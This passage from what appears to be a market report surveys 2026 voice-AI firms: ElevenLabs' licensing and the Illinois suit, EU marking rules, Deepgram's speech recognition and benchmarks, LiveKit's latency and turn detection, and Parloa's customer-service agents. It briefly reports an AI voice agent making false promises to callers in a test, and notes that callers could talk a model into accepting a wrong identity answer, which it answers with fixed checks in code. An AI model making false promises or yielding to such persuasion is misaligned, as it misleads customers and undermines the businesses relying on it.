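ElevenLabs does pay some voice owners. In November 2025 it opened the Iconic Marketplace, where customers can request famous voices for commercial use. The owners, who include Michael Caine, Matthew McConaughey and the estates of Maya Angelou and Alan Turing, can approve or refuse each request. The Illinois plaintiffs cite the marketplace as proof that ElevenLabs knows how to ask permission. ElevenLabs could reply that selling a recognisable voice is different from learning general patterns from many voices, but whether that reply holds again depends on what its models contain.

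Less famous people can also license their voices through ElevenLabs. They have earned about $22 million in total, which is less than 4 percent of the company's annual recurring revenue in September 2026. The split among them is not public, so a few popular voices may earn most of the money.

Narrators have to weigh licensing income against lost work. The plaintiffs put the usual cost of human narration at $250 to $400 per finished hour, or $2,500 to $4,000 for a ten-hour book. The same book costs at most about $48 at ElevenLabs' list price for v4. Some synthetic audiobooks would never have had a human narrator, so the price difference does not measure what narrators have lost.

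### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rules on synthetic speech. Article 50 requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can read. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, but a late change to the law gave those already on the market until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 in September, so it presumably had to comply from release, while the company's older models had until 2 December.

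The delay applies only to marking. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the other transparency duties took effect in August as planned. Since then, people who publish deepfakes have had to disclose that the content is artificial, and companies that provide voice agents have had to make sure callers know they are talking to a machine. Content in circulation before 2 August needs no mark, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, though the European Commission recommends adding one where possible.

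The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The percentage sets the maximum only when turnover exceeds €500 million, so ElevenLabs' maximum is probably still close to €15 million, a modest sum for a company valued at $11 billion. The rules should make honest uses of synthetic speech easier to recognise, but scammers are unlikely to disclose that a call is fake.

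In the United States, the FCC confirmed in February 2024 that existing limits on robocalls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI voices. This lets regulators act against callers, but not necessarily against the company whose software made the voice. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) called for a ban on impersonating individuals and for action against companies that knowingly help fraudsters. The FTC does not appear to have adopted such a rule.

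The United States also appears to have no general federal right to control copies of one's own voice. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create one. For now, people's rights depend largely on where they live. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects both real and simulated voices and allows lawsuits against companies whose tools exist mainly to make unauthorised copies. ElevenLabs could answer that most people use its software lawfully. A California law in effect since January 2025 restricts contracts that let a company replace a performer with a digital copy but don't clearly describe how the company will use it. Neither law has the fixed damages per voiceprint that make the Illinois case potentially so costly.

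## Deepgram and speech recognition

On 13 January 2026, three weeks before ElevenLabs' Series D, the San Francisco speech recognition company Deepgram (2026) announced that it had raised a $130 million Series C at a $1.3 billion valuation.

AVP, an investment firm active in Europe and North America, led the round. All of Deepgram's major existing investors took part, including Tiger Global and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm. The new investors included Twilio, SAP, Citi Ventures and ServiceNow Ventures. Twilio, which sells phone and messaging services to developers, already used Deepgram's speech recognition. ServiceNow publishes EVA-Bench, the benchmark on which a chain with Deepgram's recogniser was among the most accurate systems. ServiceNow has an interest in Deepgram's success, though nothing suggests that the investment influenced the test.

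Deepgram did not say whether the valuation was post-money. If it was, investors in the round bought a tenth of the company. According to Deborah Sophia of Reuters, Deepgram planned to spend the money on expansion in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, more languages, computing power and acquisitions.

Deepgram announced its acquisition of OfOne, which makes software that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, the same day. It did not disclose the price. Deepgram says the software achieves more than 95 percent "containment", which usually means the share of conversations that software finishes without staff taking over. A contained order can still be wrong, and the announcement does not say how many orders the figure covers. SiliconANGLE's *Real-time voice AI unicorn Deepgram raises $130M to streamline human-to-machine interactions* (2026) notes that Taco Bell and McDonald's had already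 pulled back from similar systems. Scott Stephenson, Deepgram's chief executive, told the outlet that solving the problem required hands-on work in restaurants.

### Revenue, cash and customers

Sacra estimates that Deepgram's ARR was $28 million at the end of 2024, $60 million at the end of 2025 and $100 million in August 2026. Stephenson gave a figure of more than $100 million in a video interview with theCUBE, so Sacra's August figure may just repeat his. By Sacra's numbers, Deepgram grew about 6.6 percent a month in 2026, the same pace as in 2025, and investors in January valued it at about 22 times ARR.

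Stephenson says Deepgram became cash-flow positive in 2025 and did not need the new money, according to eWEEK's *Voice AI Deepgram Hits $1.3B Unicorn Status with $130M Funding* (2026). A company with positive cash flow takes in more cash than it spends, but it may not be profitable. Deepgram had already said in a company release, *Deepgram Accelerates Into 2025* (Seals, 2025), that it ended 2024 cash-flow positive. No public accounts appear to confirm either statement.

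The usage figures are harder to interpret. Deepgram reported more than 50,000 years of processed audio in January 2025 and gave the same total in January 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated it in April. The company says its usage had been more than tripling every year, so it was presumably reusing an old number. In October it reported more than 200,000 years. Its reported number of developers also stayed at 200,000 for more than a year before rising to 650,000. The number of organisations using its technology rose from 1,300 in January to 5,000 in October, but part of that increase may also come from updating an old figure.

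### How software turns sound into text

A speech recogniser first cuts the audio into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds. For each slice, it measures the energy in several pitch bands, often 80. These measurements are called audio features. One second of speech becomes 100 × 80 = 8,000 numbers, which form a spectrogram like those some speech generators predict.

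A neural network called the encoder then represents each moment of the audio in the context of the sounds around it, because people run sounds together and the same vowel can look different after an "f" than after a "b". In the Conformer, a popular design, some layers compare neighbouring slices and others can compare distant parts of the audio.

The last part, the decoder, produces the text. The simplest kind, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), assigns each moment a letter or a blank, then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks:

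f f – r r i e – s s → fries

A CTC decoder labels every moment of the audio at once, so it is very fast, but it cannot use earlier words to choose the next one. Other decoders write one piece of text at a time, using both the encoder's output and the text so far. They are slower but better at choosing between phrases that sound alike, such as "no onions" and "know onions".

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems on the same public recordings. In its March 2026 results, the best model on short English clips was Cohere Labs Transcribe, which used a piece-by-piece decoder. It had an average error rate of 5.4 percent and processed an hour of audio in about 7 seconds. The best CTC model, one of NVIDIA's Parakeet family, took 1.3 seconds but had an error rate of 7.4 percent. Deepgram was not among the seven commercial services compared.

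Live transcription is harder than transcribing a recording. With a recording, the software can process the whole file before it writes the first word. On a live call, the audio arrives in tiny pieces, and the software has to start transcribing before the sentence is finished. It may write "can I get for" before the next word shows that the caller is saying "can I get four tacos". Live systems therefore send out partial transcripts, which they can revise as more audio arrives, before sending final versions that no longer change.

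Deepgram sells two main speech recognition models. Nova-3 handles recordings, live captions and call transcripts. Deepgram's *Measuring Streaming Latency* describes Flux as its model for voice agents. Flux also detects when the caller has finished a turn, so an agent does not need a separate detector.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of accuracy compares the software's transcript with one that a person has checked. A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word.

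word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a customer at a drive-through says "two cheeseburgers no onions and a large lemonade", which is eight words. The software writes "to cheeseburgers onions and a large lemon aid". It has substituted "to" for "two" and "lemon" for "lemonade", deleted "no" and inserted "aid":

(2 + 1 + 1) ÷ 8 = 50 percent

Only one of those four errors, the dropped "no", is likely to spoil the meal. The other three alone would give an error rate of 37.5 percent, but a language model could probably still work out the order. Dropping only "no" would give a rate of 12.5 percent, but the customer would get onions. Word error rate counts every word equally, whereas a restaurant cares most about quantities, items and the word "no". The missing "five hundred" pesos in the freight test was the same kind of error.

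The rate also depends on how the tester cleans up the text before counting errors. Most testers treat "twenty-five" and "25" as the same and ignore "um". *OpenWER* (Kuhn and Zimmermann, 2026) presents clean-up rules for each language and a way of recognising compound words. Across 52 languages, this method produced error rates up to 25 percentage points lower than common tools did. Scores from different tests are therefore hard to compare, especially outside English.

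### Deepgram against its rivals

The figures below are for recorded audio and come from a late-2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. Speed is the number of seconds of audio that a service transcribes in one second.

| Model | Word error rate | Speed | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v3 (ElevenLabs) | 1.9% | 56 | $3.33 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 (Microsoft) | 2.0% | 342 | $1.67 |
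| AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 | 2.5% | 109 | $3.50 |
| GPT Transcribe (OpenAI) | 3.3% | 64 | $4.50 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 (open weights, run by Together AI) | 4.5% | 628 | $1.50 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo (open weights, run by Groq) | 4.6% | 400 | $0.67 |
| Nova-3 (Deepgram) | 5.2% | 564 | $4.30 |

Nova-3 made nearly three times as many errors as Scribe v3 and cost about 30 percent more. If errors fell at random, about 35 percent of eight-word orders would contain at least one error with Nova-3, compared with 14 percent with Scribe. Real errors tend to cluster in noisy recordings, so both shares would probably be lower. Nova-3 was the second-fastest entry on the leaderboard, but few customers need an hour-long recording transcribed in 6 seconds instead of 64.

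Small differences in the table mean little. The same Nova-3 model scored 4.8 percent when another company, Telnyx, ran it. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test on about eight hours of audio, half of it the kind of speech people direct at voice agents and the rest from parliamentary debates and company earnings calls. Measurement noise alone would not explain the gap between Nova-3 and the leaders, though a customer might get better results by adapting a Deepgram model to its own vocabulary than by using the standard version.

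Live transcription is closer to Deepgram's main business. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) played the same audio to speech recognisers in real time and measured how long each took to return a final transcript after a detector registered the end of speech. Deepgram's Flux was the fastest, at 0.02 seconds, with a word error rate of 7.4 percent. Its Nova-3 took 0.06 seconds, with an error rate of 6.7 percent. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime took 0.14 seconds but had the lowest error rate of the three, at 3.6 percent.

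Flux was 0.12 seconds faster than Scribe, which would have shortened the typical replies of the two chains in the freight test by less than 5 percent. Most businesses would probably accept Scribe's extra delay to halve the number of errors. But the test used a separate detector to mark the end of speech, so it did not measure how well Flux recognises the end of a turn on its own. An agent that stops waiting at the right moment could save far more than a tenth of a second.

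### Is transcription becoming a commodity?

Transcription of recorded English speech is close to becoming a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price because suppliers' versions are much alike. Several companies offer error rates between 2 and 3 percent. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* advertises a price of 10 cents an hour, compared with about 26 cents for Nova-3.

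Companies can also enter the market without building a specialised product. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro came second on an earlier version of the benchmark, although Google had not trained it specifically for transcription.

Deepgram's figures suggest that many customers already pay much less than list price. Its 200,000 years of audio amount to about 105 billion minutes. Based on Sacra's estimates, the company's total revenue up to October 2026 was probably no more than about $200 million, or 0.2 cents a minute. The list price for recordings is 0.43 cents a minute, and some of the revenue came from other products. Free credits and large discounts probably explain much of the difference.

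Deepgram argues that live conversation needs more than a cheap transcript. Stephenson told SiliconANGLE that a reply has to come within half a second, so a business needs a fast recogniser that keeps working when thousands of people call at once. Deepgram also adapts models to a customer's vocabulary and lets customers run them on their own servers. Customers can run open-weight models there too, but they have to do the engineering themselves. That work can affect accuracy. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Whisper Large v3's error rate ranged from 4.1 to 10.1 percent depending on which company ran it.

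The live market looks less like a commodity. In the June test, prices ranged from $2 to $17 per 1,000 minutes, and the cheapest service got 11.9 percent of words wrong. Price also matters less on a live call. At the list price of $7.70 per 1,000 minutes that Sacra gives for Nova-3, recognition adds about 4 cents to a five-minute call, and a restaurant could easily lose more than that by getting one order wrong. The whole call costs 40 cents with Eleven Realtime, before the language model charge.

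But customers willing to pay for accuracy have a reason to choose Cartesia or ElevenLabs, which were more accurate than Deepgram in the June test. Cartesia's Ink-2 had an error rate of 3.7 percent at a delay of 0.09 seconds, for $4 per 1,000 minutes. Customers can easily replace one supplier in a chain, so Deepgram cannot count on them staying out of habit. Its steady growth shows that many still choose it, perhaps for its turn detection, reliability or negotiated prices, which these tests don't measure.

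Deepgram is also moving into products that do more than recognize speech. Its Voice Agent API, which combines speech recognition, a language model and speech generation, costs $4.50 an hour, or 7.5 cents a minute. That is almost ten times the list price of live recognition alone, though Deepgram's costs are also higher.

### Deepgram since January

In April Deepgram released a version of Flux that can follow a caller who switches among ten languages. Flux TTS, a speech generator for voice agents, followed in the summer. Stephenson says it uses earlier turns of the conversation to adjust its delivery of the next line. By mid-November Nova-3 had gained dozens of languages, including Basque and Galician, according to Releasebot's *Deepgram Release Notes* (2026). Companies in Spain have until 28 December to comply with a law that lets customers ask for service in their region's official languages.

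The biggest change came on 29 October, when Deepgram (2026) announced that it was buying Daily. Daily makes Pipecat, the free framework used in one of the chains in the freight test, and runs a network for live audio and video. Neither company disclosed the price. Dina (2026) reports in *'Keeping Pipecat open was fundamental'* that Daily had raised more than $62 million from investors. Pipecat will remain free, and an independent foundation will manage it, with some of Deepgram's competitors on the steering committee.

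Hermes Frangoudis of Agora, which sells similar infrastructure, said that selling only speech recognition was not viable in the long term. Mehta (2026), in *Why Deepgram’s acquisition of Pipecat maker is a big deal*, partly disagrees because Deepgram already sold a speech generator. He accepts, however, that making models may not be enough. The purchase gives Deepgram something to sell even to developers who prefer another company's recogniser, but Sacra points out that people who use a free framework don't have to buy anything from its owner.

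Deepgram and the Pipecat team also published the Real-Time Context Standard, a shared format for passing on information that a plain transcript loses. A recogniser can mark that the caller whispered or that a word was unclear, and the language model can instruct the speech generator to answer quietly. This addresses one of the main objections to chains, but only for information the recogniser detects. It would not help if the recogniser dropped a "no" from an order with high confidence.

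Deepgram is now building a platform on Pipecat for running complete voice agents. That puts it in closer competition with LiveKit, whose framework connects many developers to Deepgram's recognisers. The two companies still work together, and LiveKit was one of 19 partners in the marketplace Deepgram opened on 4 November.

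## LiveKit and the live audio connection

On 22 January 2026, nine days after Deepgram's announcement, LiveKit (2026) announced a $100 million Series C at a $1 billion valuation. The San Francisco company makes software for building voice agents and runs the network that connects them to callers. Index Ventures led the round. Salesforce Ventures invested for the first time, while Altimeter Capital, Redpoint Ventures and Hanabi Capital had invested before.

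If the valuation was post-money, which LiveKit did not specify, the investors bought a tenth of the company. The round brought LiveKit's total funding to about $183 million, up from the $83 million it reported after its Series B in April 2025. The announcement included no revenue figure, so outsiders cannot calculate a revenue multiple to compare with Deepgram's 22 or ElevenLabs' 33. Between the two rounds, the number of developers using LiveKit grew from more than 100,000 to more than 200,000, but many of them may pay nothing.

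Some of the investors also do business with LiveKit. Salesforce runs its customer service voice agents on LiveKit's technology. The chief executive of ElevenLabs is also an investor, although ElevenLabs' agent platform competes with LiveKit for some developers.

### From video calls to ChatGPT's voice

According to SiliconANGLE's *LiveKit raises $100M at $1B valuation* (2026), LiveKit began in 2021 as an open-source project for live audio and video, and its founders formed the company to sell a managed cloud version. The open-source code, which anyone can use and change for free, made it easier for developers to add video calls to their products when people were spending much of the pandemic on them.

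GitNation's *Open Source Voice AI*, a talk from LiveKit, describes how the company moved into AI. An OpenAI developer quietly opened a LiveKit account and used the free code to build a prototype voice interface for ChatGPT. OpenAI released the finished version in September 2023, and LiveKit published its own framework for voice agents at the same time. Most investors LiveKit spoke to still thought voice interfaces were three to five years away.

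In October 2024, LiveKit and OpenAI worked together to offer ChatGPT's newer voice technology to outside developers. LiveKit formed a similar partnership with Elon Musk's xAI in December 2025 for the Grok Voice Agent API. About a quarter of American emergency dispatch centres use LiveKit's software.

### Why live audio needs its own kind of connection

A web page normally loads through separate requests, each with one response. A conversation needs a continuous stream in both directions. A WebSocket, a web connection that stays open, can carry that stream, but it relies on TCP, the internet's usual method of reliable delivery.

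TCP delivers every packet of data in order. If one goes missing, the receiving computer holds back everything after it until the resent packet arrives. This suits a bank statement, where every digit matters, but on a call the listener hears a gap of perhaps a few hundred milliseconds and then a burst of delayed speech.

WebRTC, an open standard that all the main browsers support, usually sends audio over UDP, which does not wait for lost packets. LiveKit's *Why WebRTC beats WebSockets for realtime voice AI* gives the example of a lost packet containing 20 milliseconds of sound, which a listener would hardly notice. WebRTC also holds incoming audio briefly in a "jitter buffer" to smooth out uneven arrival times. When packets are late, it can stretch the sound slightly, then speed it up to catch up. Its echo cancellation keeps the agent from mistaking its own voice for the caller's.

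LiveKit sells WebRTC services, so it has an interest in this comparison. An OpenAI engineer told WebRTC.ventures (2026) that WebRTC is "just the means" to a responsive conversation and that his team has no strong attachment to it. Lackman's *I Tested Our WebSocket Audio Pipeline with WebRTC* describes trying LiveKit in a large company's phone system and going back to WebSockets. There, the caller's voice arrived over the phone network, and the WebSocket only linked one company's servers to another's, where packet loss is presumably rare. WebRTC's advantage should be greatest for someone talking to an app over mobile data or poor Wi-Fi.

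### The route from caller to agent

Audio from an app goes to a nearby LiveKit server, which forwards the packets without decoding them. Ordinary phone calls join LiveKit's network through phone companies. The network carries the audio to the computer running the agent, whose software runs it through a chain of models, often in other companies' data centres. The resulting audio returns to the caller by the same route.

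Distance limits how fast this can be. Singapore is about 15,000 kilometres from the eastern United States, and light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second:

2 × 15,000 km ÷ 200,000 km per second = 0.15 seconds, or 150 milliseconds for a round trip

LiveKit puts the real figure at 230 to 280 milliseconds because cables do not run straight and the data passes through many exchanges. A nearby server can send the audio by a better route, but no server can bring the round trip below 150 milliseconds if the agent runs in America. LiveKit therefore also hosts customers' agents, and some of the models they use, in data centres around the world.

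### Knowing when the caller has finished

The simplest way to detect the end of a turn is to wait for a set period of silence. Picovoice's *Voice UX* explains that the agent interrupts callers if this period is too short and replies slowly if it is too long. With a limit of 300 milliseconds, the agent interrupts a caller who pauses for half a second while reading out a booking number. With a limit of 700, it waits through that pause but adds 700 milliseconds of silence before every reply. Most systems still use a fixed limit in that range, according to *TurnWave*, the page for a turn-detection model meant to replace such limits.

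In December 2024 LiveKit released a language model that estimates from the transcript whether the caller has more to say. If a caller says "I need to think about that for a moment" and goes quiet, an agent that relies on a silence timer will soon interrupt, but the words show that it should wait. *Using a transformer to improve end of turn detection* reports that in LiveKit's tests the model cut unintended interruptions by 85 percent compared with silence detection alone, and wrongly judged that a caller had more to say 3 percent of the time. A version released a year later cut interruptions by another 39 percent.

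A transcript sometimes does not show whether a caller has finished speaking. A caller who asks for one large pizza and pauses may be done or may be about to add garlic bread. The words are the same in both cases, but a rising pitch often means that more is coming. In June 2026, LiveKit's *Solving end-of-turn detection* introduced a detector that works directly from the audio. One part analyses meaning, another analyses timing and intonation, and the detector combines the two into a single prediction. It does not need to wait for a transcript, and speech recognition errors cannot mislead it.

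LiveKit compared detectors by how often they cut callers off at a given average delay:

| Detector | False cut-offs at 300 milliseconds | False cut-offs at 600 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| LiveKit Turn Detector v1 | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Deepgram Flux | 12.9% | 9.9% |

The result is awkward for Deepgram, since built-in turn detection is one of the main reasons to choose Flux over a more accurate recogniser. LiveKit designed the test that its own model won, but it published the test and the recordings, so Deepgram could check the result. TurnWave's developers have already used both to score their own model.

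LiveKit's claim that end-of-turn detection is "a solved problem" for agents built on its software seems premature. If the 4.5 percent applies to each turn, an agent would cut a caller off about once in a conversation where the caller speaks 20 times. BlogGeek.me's *OpenAI just changed how Voice AI is built* quotes OpenAI's Justin Uberti, one of the original designers of WebRTC, as saying that a detector that works 95 percent of the time is "just not going to be good enough".

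### One reply in milliseconds

A latency budget adds up the delays between the caller's last word and the agent's first. The budget below combines figures from several companies, so it describes a plausible fast chain, not a measured one.

LiveKit advertises a network delay of less than 100 milliseconds, which this report takes to be the total for both directions. Its detector took an average of 295 milliseconds when it was allowed to cut callers off 10 percent of the time. Deepgram's Nova-3 took 60 milliseconds to finish its transcript in Artificial Analysis' June test, and ElevenLabs says its fast speech models take about 100 milliseconds.

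The language model's share of the response time is harder to establish. LiveKit wrote in *Show HN*, a post about its first turn detector, that complete systems could respond in 300 to 500 milliseconds. Subtracting 60 milliseconds for recognition and 100 for speech from the midpoint of that range gives a rough estimate of 240 milliseconds for the model's first words. A large model could take much longer.

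| Step | Delay if each step waits for the last | Delay added when steps overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Network, both directions | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Detecting the end of the turn | 295 ms | 295 ms |
| Finishing the transcript | 60 ms | 0 ms |
| First words from the language model | 240 ms | 5 ms |
| First audio from text to speech | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| **Total** | **795 ms** | **500 ms** |

The steps overlap because the recogniser can finish the transcript and the language model can begin a reply while the detector is still waiting to confirm that the caller has finished. Those two steps take 300 milliseconds, 5 more than the wait. Early generation is on by default, according to Future AGI's guide to LiveKit's settings. If the caller goes on, the software discards the draft, but the customer may still have to pay for it. The speech generator starts on the first few words of the reply, so its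 100-millisecond delay does not grow with the length of the answer.

Even 500 milliseconds is two and a half times the usual gap between human speakers, which is at most about 200. The end-of-turn wait alone is longer than that gap, so faster models and networks could not make the agent reply as quickly as a person. As Shapland (2025) points out in *Why ChatGPT Keeps Interrupting You*, people reply this quickly because they plan what to say while the other person is still talking. Early generation does something similar, but the agent still waits for the detector before it speaks.

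An agent that interrupts callers less often takes longer to respond. At a false cut-off rate of 5 percent, LiveKit's detector takes 543 milliseconds, which raises the total to 1,043 milliseconds without overlap or 743 with it. A caller in Singapore talking to an agent in the eastern United States would wait another 130 to 180 milliseconds.

LiveKit's chain took 3.1 seconds in the freight test, about six times the budget's overlapped total. But the chain also had to query approval software, and the budget excludes tool calls. For many businesses, a slow reservation system probably adds more delay than LiveKit can remove.

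### When the caller interrupts

Callers also interrupt the agent. The documentation for Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, describes the usual sequence, in which the software detects speech, discards the audio it has not yet played, ends the reply and transcribes what the caller is saying. LiveKit's framework also shortens its record of the conversation to what the caller heard. Without that step, an agent interrupted after listing the first of three flights would carry on as if the caller had heard about all three.

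A simple speech detector also makes the agent stop talking when there is a cough, a television or a murmured "mm-hmm" in the background or from the caller. LiveKit's *Solving unwanted interruptions with Adaptive Interruption Handling* introduced a model in March 2026 that uses features such as pitch, rhythm and how sharply a sound begins to distinguish these sounds from real interruptions. LiveKit trained it on hundreds of hours of conversation between people, because callers rarely murmur naturally to agents that stop at every noise.

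The model filtered out 51 percent of the sounds for which a simple detector would have stopped the agent. It typically needed 216 milliseconds of the caller's speech to recognise an interruption. Given half a second, it caught every real interruption in LiveKit's test, but 14 percent of the sounds it classed as interruptions were false alarms. After a false alarm, the agent can resume from where it stopped.

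### Earning money from free software

LiveKit's framework and basic server software are free. Customers pay for LiveKit Cloud, which includes the worldwide network, hosting for agents, phone connections and tools for finding out why a call went wrong. LiveKit also resells access to other companies' models through LiveKit Inference, so a customer can pay one bill instead of several.

A company with enough engineers can run the free software on its own servers and pay LiveKit nothing. A Jobmeerkat listing, *Sales Development Representative (West Coast)* (2026), shows that LiveKit wants its salespeople to be able to explain why a customer might choose a managed service over self-hosting. The best reason is probably the work involved, since a global service needs servers in many regions, spare capacity for sudden peaks and staff who can fix a fault during live calls.

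LiveKit has also used its best models to attract customers to its cloud. It included the interruption model at no extra cost for agents hosted there, but limited other agents to 40,000 requests a month. LiveKit later made both that model and the full turn detector available to self-hosted agents in live use. This may cost LiveKit little, since customers who run agents on their own servers can still pay for its network and Inference service.

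LiveKit's largest customers have the strongest reason to leave, and OpenAI has already built a replacement. *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* (Zhang and McDonald, 2026) describes the WebRTC system that now carries ChatGPT's voice conversations. LiveKit's forwarding servers suit group calls, but most of OpenAI's sessions connect one person to one model. OpenAI therefore ends the WebRTC connection at a gateway and passes the audio to its models in a simpler form.

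BlogGeek.me's *WebRTC for Voice AI* predicts that more voice services will adopt such gateways, and notes that large WebRTC customers have often started with a cloud supplier and later built their own systems. In January, LiveKit named OpenAI first among its customers. Neither company has said how much OpenAI paid or whether it still buys anything from LiveKit, so the effect on LiveKit's revenue is unknown. Few other companies have more than 900 million weekly users to justify the engineering, so OpenAI's departure is weak evidence about what a typical customer will do.

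Among smaller customers, the greater risk to LiveKit is a bundled service. GPT-Live handles turn-taking and interruptions itself and also works on phone calls. One healthcare customer told OpenAI that switching from a chain of models had removed 23,000 lines of code, 80 percent of its code base. If models like GPT-Live become standard, LiveKit's turn detector will matter much less. BlogGeek.me argues that these models make WebRTC more necessary because audio has to flow constantly in both directions. But OpenAI also offers its own WebRTC connection.

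LiveKit, like ElevenLabs, has responded by letting customers switch between models. Developers can use GPT-Live through LiveKit's framework, and LiveKit bills them for usage if they access it through its Inference service. This protects LiveKit's position between developers and models better than it protects its profits, because OpenAI sets the model's price and also sells it directly.

LiveKit has added services that a model supplier may not provide. In January it relied on three partners to test agents with simulated callers. By October it was selling its own version, Agent Simulations, so it now competes with those partners. It also released a tool for controlling robots remotely, in June, and began metering usage by the second in August.

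LiveKit may benefit from some of OpenAI's engineering. Uberti and Malkani describe changes to WebRTC that cut the network round trips needed to start a session from six to one. If each round trip takes 250 milliseconds, that would cut the wait before a conversation from 1.5 seconds to 0.25 seconds. OpenAI published the changes as open specifications, and Pion, a free WebRTC library that LiveKit also uses, already supports them.

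## Parloa and Decagon, which automate customer service

A large company can buy a finished phone agent from Parloa or Decagon instead of building one from parts like LiveKit's and Deepgram's. Both firms raised a Series D in January 2026, each at three times its previous valuation.

### Two rounds in two weeks

Malte Kosub and Stefan Ostwald founded Parloa in Berlin in 2018. On 15 January Parloa (2026) announced that it had raised $350 million at a $3 billion valuation. General Catalyst, an American venture firm, led the round, and two of its executives were to join Parloa's supervisory board. Parloa's previous round raised $120 million at a $1 billion valuation. The company says that round took place seven months earlier, but its December announcement (Parloa, 2025) gives the date as May, which was eight months earlier.

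Decagon, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, announced its $250 million round on 28 January at a valuation of $4.5 billion, up from $1.5 billion in June 2025. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas had already reported talks at $4 billion to $5 billion in *Customer Support AI Startup Decagon in Talks to Raise at $4 Billion*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Customer Support Startup Decagon Valued at $4.5 Billion* (2026) confirms that the valuation includes the new money, so the investors bought about 5.6 percent of the company. Parloa did not specify whether its valuation includes the new money, but if it does, its investors bought 11.7 percent.

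Decagon's valuation is somewhat better evidence than Parloa's of what the market would pay, because its lead investors, Coatue Management and Index Ventures, had no earlier stake in the company. General Catalyst and the other investors named in Tech.eu's *Parloa raises $350M, tripling valuation to $3BN* already owned part of Parloa.

Parloa is more open about revenue. In December 2025 it reported ARR of more than $50 million and net revenue retention of 150 percent, which normally means that customers from a year earlier now spend 50 percent more in total, even after accounting for those who left. TechCrunch's *Parloa triples its valuation in 8 months to $3B with $350M raise* reports that PolyAI, a British competitor, expected to end 2025 with $40 million, so Parloa was not far ahead.

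In June 2025 Decagon said only that its ARR was "eight figures", or between $10 million and $99 million, and it gave no figure in January. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether investors valued Decagon above Parloa because it earned more or because they expected more of it.

Parloa had 380 employees in January and reportedly 430 by May, according to The Next Web's *Parloa turns its $350 million war chest into a partnership web* (2026). *German AI Startup Parloa Jumps to $3 Billion Valuation*, from domain-b, gives a target of about 600 by the end of 2026. To reach it, Parloa would have to hire roughly twice as fast as it did between January and May. Sacra reports that more than 300 Decagon employees could take part in a share sale in March, which is the best available figure for that company's headcount.

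Parloa's customers include the insurer Allianz, Booking.com and HealthEquity, which administers American health savings accounts. *Berlin is knorke*, from the city's business development agency, Berlin Partner, also lists the travel company TUI and the sports retailer Decathlon. Decagon says it signed more than 100 large customers in 2025. Its customers include Avis, Hertz, Duolingo and the financial company Chime.

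According to Decagon, 53 percent of its customers replaced older systems such as phone menus, 33 percent had no automation before, and 14 percent chose Decagon over building their own agent. The last figure does not show how often companies prefer to build, because companies that built their own agents are not Decagon customers.

### A changed flight

Parloa's customers describe an agent in ordinary language, setting its role, instructions, limits and the tools it may use. During a call, Parloa's software sends a language model those instructions and the conversation so far, and the model can then reply, look something up or use a tool, according to *Parloa builds service agents customers want to talk to* (2026), an account by OpenAI, one of Parloa's suppliers.

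If a passenger calls an airline to change a flight, the agent first has to verify who is calling. It asks for a booking reference and surname, and fixed code compares them with the airline's records. A persuasive caller might talk a language model into accepting a wrong answer, so it is safer to leave the decision to that code and keep the booking tools locked until the check succeeds. Parloa lets its customers enforce this kind of sequence.

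Next the agent needs the passenger's booking and the airline's policy. It gets the booking from the reservation system through a tool call. The policy may fill hundreds of pages, so the software searches it for the relevant passages and gives those to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In this case, it finds that the ticket allows changes for $40 until two hours before departure. If the search turns up last year's policy instead, the agent will probably quote the wrong fee in the same confident tone, so someone at the airline has to keep the documents current.

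For the change itself, the airline can set a fixed chain of steps: find a seat on Friday, state the price, wait for a yes, take the payment and reissue the ticket. The model handles the conversation, while the chain prevents it from charging the passenger before finding a seat. Parloa can also split the work among sub-agents, each with instructions for one job, such as identification or booking changes. It adopted this design because small edits to one long set of instructions could have unintended effects elsewhere.

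Before the call ends, the software can reread the reservation to check that it shows Friday. This would catch a failed update but not a false promise like those GPT-Live made in the freight test. If the agent also promised a free upgrade, the reservation could still show Friday, and a person or another model would have to compare the conversation with the record to find the promise.

Some calls still need a person. The passenger may ask for one, fail the identity check or want the airline to waive the fee because of a funeral. A good handover includes the result of the identity check and a short summary, so the passenger does not have to start again. The airline must also decide how readily the agent transfers calls. If the agent transfers too many, staff spend their time on work the software could have finished, but if it transfers too few, the callers with the hardest problems get stuck.

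### Rehearsals with simulated callers

Before a Parloa agent takes real calls, one language model plays the customer while another runs the agent. For the airline, the simulated passenger might give a wrong booking reference twice or change its mind after hearing the fee. Parloa says its customers can run thousands of these conversations across many scenarios.

Fixed rules check anything with a definite answer, such as whether the agent verified the passenger before opening the booking. Another language model reads the conversation and scores matters of judgment, such as whether the agent explained the fee clearly.

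Even a perfect result leaves room for rare mistakes. If an agent makes no serious error in a number of independent test calls, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at 95 percent confidence:

3 ÷ number of test calls = 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 percent

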